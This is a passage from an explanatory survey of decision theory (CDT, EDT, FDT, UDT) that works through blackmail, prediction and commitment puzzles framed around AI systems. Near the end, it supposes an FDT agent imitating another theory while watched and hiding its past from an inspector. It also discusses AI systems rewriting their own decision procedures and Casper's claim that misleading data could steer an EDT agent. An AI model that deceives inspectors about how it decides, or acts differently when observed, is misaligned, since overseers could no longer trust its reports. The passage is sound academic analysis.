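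Cooper and colleagues also ask when one can model a predictor as though she ran simulations, whether or not she does. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who has to choose twice and forgets her first choice before making the second. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates each time with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Theodora would cooperate with the same probability if she simulated Dorothea three times before each choice, then did what the majority of the simulations did with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. There would then be six simulations and one real Dorothea, so Dorothea uses a generalised form of the thirders' method to give herself a 1/7 chance of being real, and applies CDT.

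This exact method works only if the relation between the agent's probabilities and the other party's takes a certain algebraic form. Cooper and colleagues have a more general method for any relation that has a slope everywhere. They prove that CDT then always permits the policy it would have been best to choose in advance. CDT may also permit worse policies, so the agent won't necessarily choose the best one.

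The proof also does not cover relations with sudden jumps. Cooper and colleagues show that for some of these, no reasonable way of assigning the probabilities always makes CDT compatible with the best policy. A blackmailer who releases his virus only if the chance of payment is above 90% creates such a jump, since a system that pays 91% of the time gets a demand and one that pays 89% does not. The proof therefore does not cover his case, although CDT with suitable probabilities might still handle it.

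For some early inspections, even binding oneself is no use under CDT. Cooper and colleagues mention a predictor who relies on the agent's DNA at birth. Setting aside possibilities involving simulations, CDT recommends two-boxing at every moment of the agent's life, because the agent could never have influenced the prediction.

### FDT and the old code

An FDT or UDT system refuses to pay, whether or not it has a chance to rewrite itself. It reasons that the researcher's prediction is about the procedure it is now using. If that procedure leads to paying, he will have predicted this and released the virus, and the system loses $100 million. If it leads to refusing, he will have predicted that, and the system loses nothing. The researcher can follow this reasoning from the old code, so he never makes the demand.

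The blackmailer doesn't have to be a perfect predictor. Suppose he mistakenly releases the virus against a fraction e of the systems that would refuse, and against all that would pay. The expected loss from refusing is then e × $150 million, which is less than the $100 million lost by paying if e is below two thirds. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an FDT agent should refuse even when it has received the demand and knows that the blackmailer predicted wrongly. The agent also doesn't want to switch to CDT for the occasion, because it expects that agents disposed to switch would attract more blackmail.

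It is not enough for the system to choose a general policy before it sees what has happened. Soares and Fallenstein consider a version of CDT that does this and refuses ordinary blackmail, where the researcher's information comes from the system as it now is, because a policy of refusing causes him to leave it alone. It still pays in Retro Blackmail, because a policy chosen now has no causal effect on a prediction from the original code. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, proposes a "policy-based" causal decision theory in which predictions and simulations of the agent count as depending on its policy. He therefore has to explain what a policy is and when it exists. To influence a prediction made from the original code, the policy presumably has to be in place when someone writes that code.

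FDT avoids this question about timing, but it still needs an account of what would follow if a fixed procedure had a different output. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that tries to work this out by searching for proofs. It lists the outcomes from best to worst, here losses of $0, $100 million and $150 million, and looks for a proof that one of its policies leads to the best of them. It can prove that it loses nothing if it refuses, so it refuses.

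This method can go wrong when the search assesses another program. Suppose a program always outputs "Low", which is worth 1, although "Medium" would be worth 2 and "High" 3. One can prove that the program does not output "Medium". In standard logic a false assumption implies everything, so one can also prove that the program gets 3 if it outputs "Medium". The search may then pick "Medium" as the best choice. Soares and Fallenstein report that UDT avoids this mistake when it assesses its own choices, but they doubt that proofs of this kind capture what people mean when they ask what would have happened.

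One could instead draw something like a causal diagram, with the outputs of programs as extra nodes. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* says that nobody has a general method for constructing such diagrams, and that they may not handle anything more complicated than the same program running in two places. The researcher's old code could easily be more complicated than that, since he might have it in a different programming language or use a rough model of it that is right 80% of the time. FDT needs a way to determine how much his prediction depends on the system's present procedure, and Soares and Fallenstein have no general account of this.

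Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason without much trouble about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. People also have some ability to notice when others are predicting them and to take this into account.

The missing theory matters most when the system has changed since the researcher copied it. Suppose it began as a CDT system and an engineer later replaced its decision procedure with FDT. If the researcher could foresee this from what he had, his prediction depends on what FDT recommends, and the system should refuse to pay. If he had no way of knowing about the engineer, he predicted what the old CDT system would do, so his prediction doesn't depend on the new procedure and even FDT recommends paying the $100 million.

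## Evidential and functional decision theorists

An FDT system that pays the researcher because he has only its old CDT code would have saved $100 million if he had known about the engineer. It loses that money because he thinks it is a CDT system. So EDT and FDT agents, like CDT agents, can gain by changing what others believe about how they decide. EDT agents can gain by seeming indifferent to bad news, and FDT agents by seeming unable to adapt to an opponent.

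### Evidential Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein describe an AI system that has invested in a company whose chief executive is the subject of rumours. The system thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal, which would lose it $150 million. An honest researcher has its source code and can predict it perfectly. He finds out whether there is a scandal, then predicts whether the system would pay him $100 million if he sent it a certain message. He sends the message only if one of these is true:

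- There is no scandal, and the system will pay.
- There is a scandal, and the system will refuse.

The message explains this rule and asks for the money, but does not reveal whether there is a scandal.

An EDT system that receives the message reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, but if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays. Soares and Fallenstein object that the payment is wasted, since it has no effect on whether there is a scandal. A CDT system refuses for this reason. The losses, in millions of dollars, are:

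| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| System would pay | 100 (message arrives) | 150 (no message) | 100.2 |
| System would refuse | 0 (no message) | 150 (message arrives) | 0.6 |

An EDT system would therefore save $99.6 million on average if the researcher expected it to refuse.

Suppose another researcher follows the same rule but has no access to the code, and the system convinces him that it would refuse. He will now write only if there is a scandal. If his message arrives and the system knows what he believes, it can infer that the scandal is real. It would then lose $250 million by paying and $150 million by refusing, so EDT recommends refusing. The researcher may still be wrong about the system's theory, but he is right about what it will do. The hitchhiker has to break his promise to profit from a false belief, whereas the researcher's belief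 comes true without self-modification as long as the EDT system knows he holds it.

If the system does not know what he predicted, its own choice is evidence about his prediction, but EDT recommends paying only if this evidence is very strong. Suppose he is right 99% of the time, whether the system would pay or refuse. If the system refuses, either he correctly predicted that and there is a scandal (0.4% × 99% = 0.396%), or he wrongly predicted that it would pay and there is no scandal (99.6% × 1% = 0.996%). The probability of a scandal is then only about 28%, and refusing has an expected loss of about $43 million, so an EDT system refuses. It pays only if he is right more than about 99.8% of the time. If the prior probability of a scandal were 50%, he would need to be right only five times out of six.

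### What an EDT agent has to change

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, called XOR Blackmail, the bad news is a termite infestation that would cost $1,000,000, and the letter asks for $1,000. They use it to answer two common defences of EDT. The tickle defence says that in the smoking lesion problem, an agent who notices her own urge to smoke already has evidence of the lesion, so smoking tells her nothing more. Ratification means choosing only acts that one would still endorse on the assumption that one was going to choose them. Neither defence helps with the letter, because even an agent that knows it is going to pay still thinks that refusing would mean termites, so it endorses paying. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, agrees that both defences fail when the correlation is perfect.

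According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the only way to keep an EDT agent from paying is to make it assign probability zero to paying. The expected value conditional on paying is then undefined, so the agent cannot consider paying. This would change the agent's belief about itself but not its decision theory. However, someone else would first have to work out the right choice and then convince the agent that it would make that choice. Yudkowsky and Soares object, following the causal decision theorist James Joyce, that a theory that needs this much help cannot be the correct account of rational choice.

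The agent could also rewrite itself to refuse. Before the agent knows whether a message has arrived, EDT recommends this change, because becoming a refuser would be evidence that the researcher predicted a refusal. EDT recommends it even if the researcher already has the agent's code, whereas a CDT agent in Retro Blackmail rejects a similar change once the researcher has its code. After the message arrives, an EDT agent rejects the change too, because becoming a refuser would then be evidence of a scandal.

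Casper adds that someone could make an EDT agent do almost anything by giving it misleading data about how agents like it fare. He suggests that even a highly capable AI system might keep this weakness indefinitely, because it would rarely cause trouble in ordinary situations.

### The number-naming game

An FDT agent refuses to pay in XOR Blackmail, because whether there are termites does not depend on its decision procedure. But as in Retro Blackmail, it pays a blackmailer who too often threatens agents that would refuse. In Yudkowsky and Soares's Mechanical Blackmail problem, paying costs the agent $1,000 and refusing a demand costs it $1,000,000, so it pays if the blackmailer threatens more than 0.1% of the agents that would refuse. It would do even better if she thought that it never paid, because she would then seldom threaten it.

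Soares and Fallenstein discuss a game by Vladimir Slepnev in which an agent's skill at prediction works against it. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise neither gets anything. One player is a UDT agent that can simulate the other, who is human. The human does not know exactly how UDT works but has heard that it predicts people very well. He concludes that if he writes 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1. He is right, so he gets $9 and the agent gets $1.

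The agent would get $5 if he thought it was going to write 5 whatever he did:

| | Human writes 5 | Human writes 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent adapts to his number | $5 each | $1 for the agent, $9 for him |
| Agent always writes 5 | $5 each | Nothing for either |

It does not have to convince him completely. Let g be his probability that the agent adapts. Writing 9 is worth 9g dollars to him and writing 5 is worth $5, so he writes 9 only if g is more than 5/9, or about 56%.

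In Farrell and Rabin's terms, the statement "I will write 5" is self-committing, because if he believes it, he writes 5, and the agent then does best to write 5 too. As in Evidential Blackmail, believing the statement makes it true. But the statement is not self-signalling, because an agent that always adapts would also like him to believe it. The agent might do better to persuade him that it cannot simulate him, since it then could not adapt to his number. It could also write down its 5 first and show it to him, which is an outside commitment.

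### Why the opponent is stubborn

A UDT agent refuses blackmail, yet Soares and Fallenstein show that the version of UDT that searches for proofs writes 1 here. If the agent can prove that the human writes 9, the best outcome it can prove for itself is $1. A defender of UDT would say that an ideal agent should choose a policy of writing 5 even against a 9, because people who foresee this will not write 9. But it is difficult to specify an algorithm that reliably reasons this way.

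Whether the policy is a good one also depends on why the opponent writes 9:

| Why the opponent writes 9 | If the agent were known never to adapt | FDT agent writes |
|---|---|---|
| He worked out that the agent would adapt | He would write 5 | 5 |
| It is a machine that has always printed 9, built for some other purpose | It would still print 9 | 1 |
| It is a machine that somebody built to exploit agents that adapt | Nobody would have built it | 5 |

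In the first and third cases, the 9 depends on the agent's procedure, so an FDT agent refuses to adapt. In the second case, refusing would only lose it a dollar.

The agent may not be able to tell these cases apart. Suppose that a share s of opponents would write 5 if they expected the agent not to adapt, and that the rest write 9 regardless. Refusing to adapt is then worth 5s dollars to the agent and adapting is worth $1, so it should refuse if s is more than 20%. A calculating opponent therefore has reason to deceive the FDT agent into mistaking him for a machine that has always printed 9.

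One compromise is for the agent to adapt at random, slightly less than five times in nine. If the agent writes 1 against a 9 with 55% probability and otherwise writes 5, a calculating opponent expects only $4.95 from writing 9, so he writes 5. Against a machine that really is fixed on 9, the agent still averages 55 cents. This works only if the opponent knows the agent's rule before he chooses.

The opponent could also reason about policies and commit to writing 9 whatever the agent does, leaving the agent to adapt. According to *The Commitment Races problem*, agents that choose by consequences are "cravenly submissive" to commitments they have already learned about, so each has an incentive to commit before it learns much about the others. But an agent that hurries has less time to work out which commitment is wise. If both players commit to 9, neither gets anything.

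### An opponent that contains the answer

dankane, who also discussed the population with 1% CDT agents, described an opponent against which a UDT agent does worse than a CDT agent even though the opponent treats them identically. The opponent is a program for the prisoner's dilemma with a copy of UDT in its code. It works out what UDT would do against this very program, and then does the same thing itself, whoever it is playing.

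A UDT agent cooperates and gets 2, for the same reason it cooperates with an exact copy of itself. The program therefore cooperates with everybody, so a CDT agent can defect against it and get 3.

One can also build the program with a copy of CDT. It then defects against everybody. The scores against the two versions are:

| Opponent contains | UDT player | CDT player |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of UDT | 2 | 3 |
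| A copy of CDT | 1 | 1 |

dankane compares the players within each row, because both are then facing the same opponent. On this comparison, CDT never does worse than UDT. A UDT defender in the discussion compared how each theory does against its own copy, which gives UDT 2 and CDT 1. On this view, the UDT agent does not miss a chance to get 3, because its procedure cannot defect while the copy of that procedure cooperates. dankane replied that 3 is still available to anyone who isn't a UDT agent.

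They also disagreed about whether the program reads minds. The program's critic thought it must, since it contains a perfect copy of the player's way of thinking. dankane answered that UDT's code is only a long number, which happens to appear in this program and would be there whoever was playing. The critic then suggested that a UDT agent could use some detail of its memory to tell whether it was the player or the copy, then cooperate as the copy, defect as the player, and get 3. dankane changed the program to give the copy random memories that the agent might have had, so that the agent could not use its memory to tell which one it was.

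A UDT agent cannot gain by deceiving this program, because the program forms no belief about its opponent. UDT also does not recommend that the agent rewrite itself as a defector, because the copy would make the same decision and the program would defect. The agent would gain a point if an engineer turned it into a defector without the copy taking this into account.

### When the theory itself is punished

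Some inspectors might care only about which decision theory an agent follows. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to agents only if she predicts that they follow EDT. An FDT agent cannot earn this money by keeping promises or taking one box. If she relies on what it tells her, it can claim to follow EDT. If she watches what it does, it can imitate an EDT agent while she is looking, for example by giving up smoking in the lesion problem. But if she reads its program, it must actually adopt EDT, which might lose it more money than it gains. The first time it faced Soares and Fallenstein's researcher, it could expect to lose $99.6 million more than it would have under FDT.

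If an inspector fines agents for following FDT, an FDT agent can avoid the fine by adopting any other way of deciding. It could replace its theory with a long list of instructions that prescribe the same acts, which would change its reasoning but not its behavior. A CDT program preparing for Newcomb's predictor can instead keep its theory and change one act. But if the inspector fines any agent that has ever followed FDT, it is too late to change, and the agent can only try to hide its past.

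Yudkowsky and Soares do not think such cases count against a theory, because one can invent an inspector who ruins the followers of any theory, so no theory can do best in every problem. They therefore compare theories only on "fair" problems, and report finding no intuitively fair problem where FDT loses to a rival. Their claim that FDT agents have no wish to change their theory is also limited to fair problems. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Fair problem class*, defines these as problems in which payoffs depend on agents' choices and policies, not directly on their algorithms. For example, a prize for choosing alphabetically is unfair if an agent that makes the same choice for another reason does not get it.

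This definition does not exclude everything FDT's defenders want it to exclude. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a game in which someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The payoffs depend only on acts, but an FDT agent always loses and other agents may win. They suggest comparing the FDT agent's result with a CDT agent's result in a matching game that uses a copy of the CDT agent. dankane's opponent raises the same problem, and his critic made the same kind of comparison. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no general way to construct the matching game.

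A critic can also ask why fairness should matter to an agent that has to live with unfair inspectors. Casper judges a decision theory by whether an agent that wants to maximise its utility would commit to it in advance. By this standard, a fine for following a theory counts against the theory if the agent expects to meet someone who will impose the fine. FDT's defenders can answer that the fine is only a reason to get rid of the theory, and does not show that the theory's advice is wrong. But causal decision theorists say something similar about Newcomb's problem. Schwarz denies that we can judge how rational a pattern of behaviour is by how well it turns out for the agent. If he is right, FDT's success in fair problems does not show that it is correct either.

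In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) use new counterexamples to argue against both EDT and CDT. In one, they consider an act optimal even though it is causally dominated, meaning that some other act would have better effects regardless of the facts the agent can't influence. A causal decision theorist is unlikely to agree, so this example probably won't settle the dispute.

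The definition of fairness may also exclude games against FDT agents themselves. In the number-naming game, an FDT agent gives way to a machine that has always printed 9 but not to a person who calculated that 9 would work. A defender can say that these opponents have different policies, since the person would have written 5 against an agent he expected not to adapt. But a machine built to exploit the agent has the same policy as one built for another purpose, and the FDT agent treats them differently because of their history. To call this fair, FDT's defenders would probably have to say that the real opponent is the person who built the machine.
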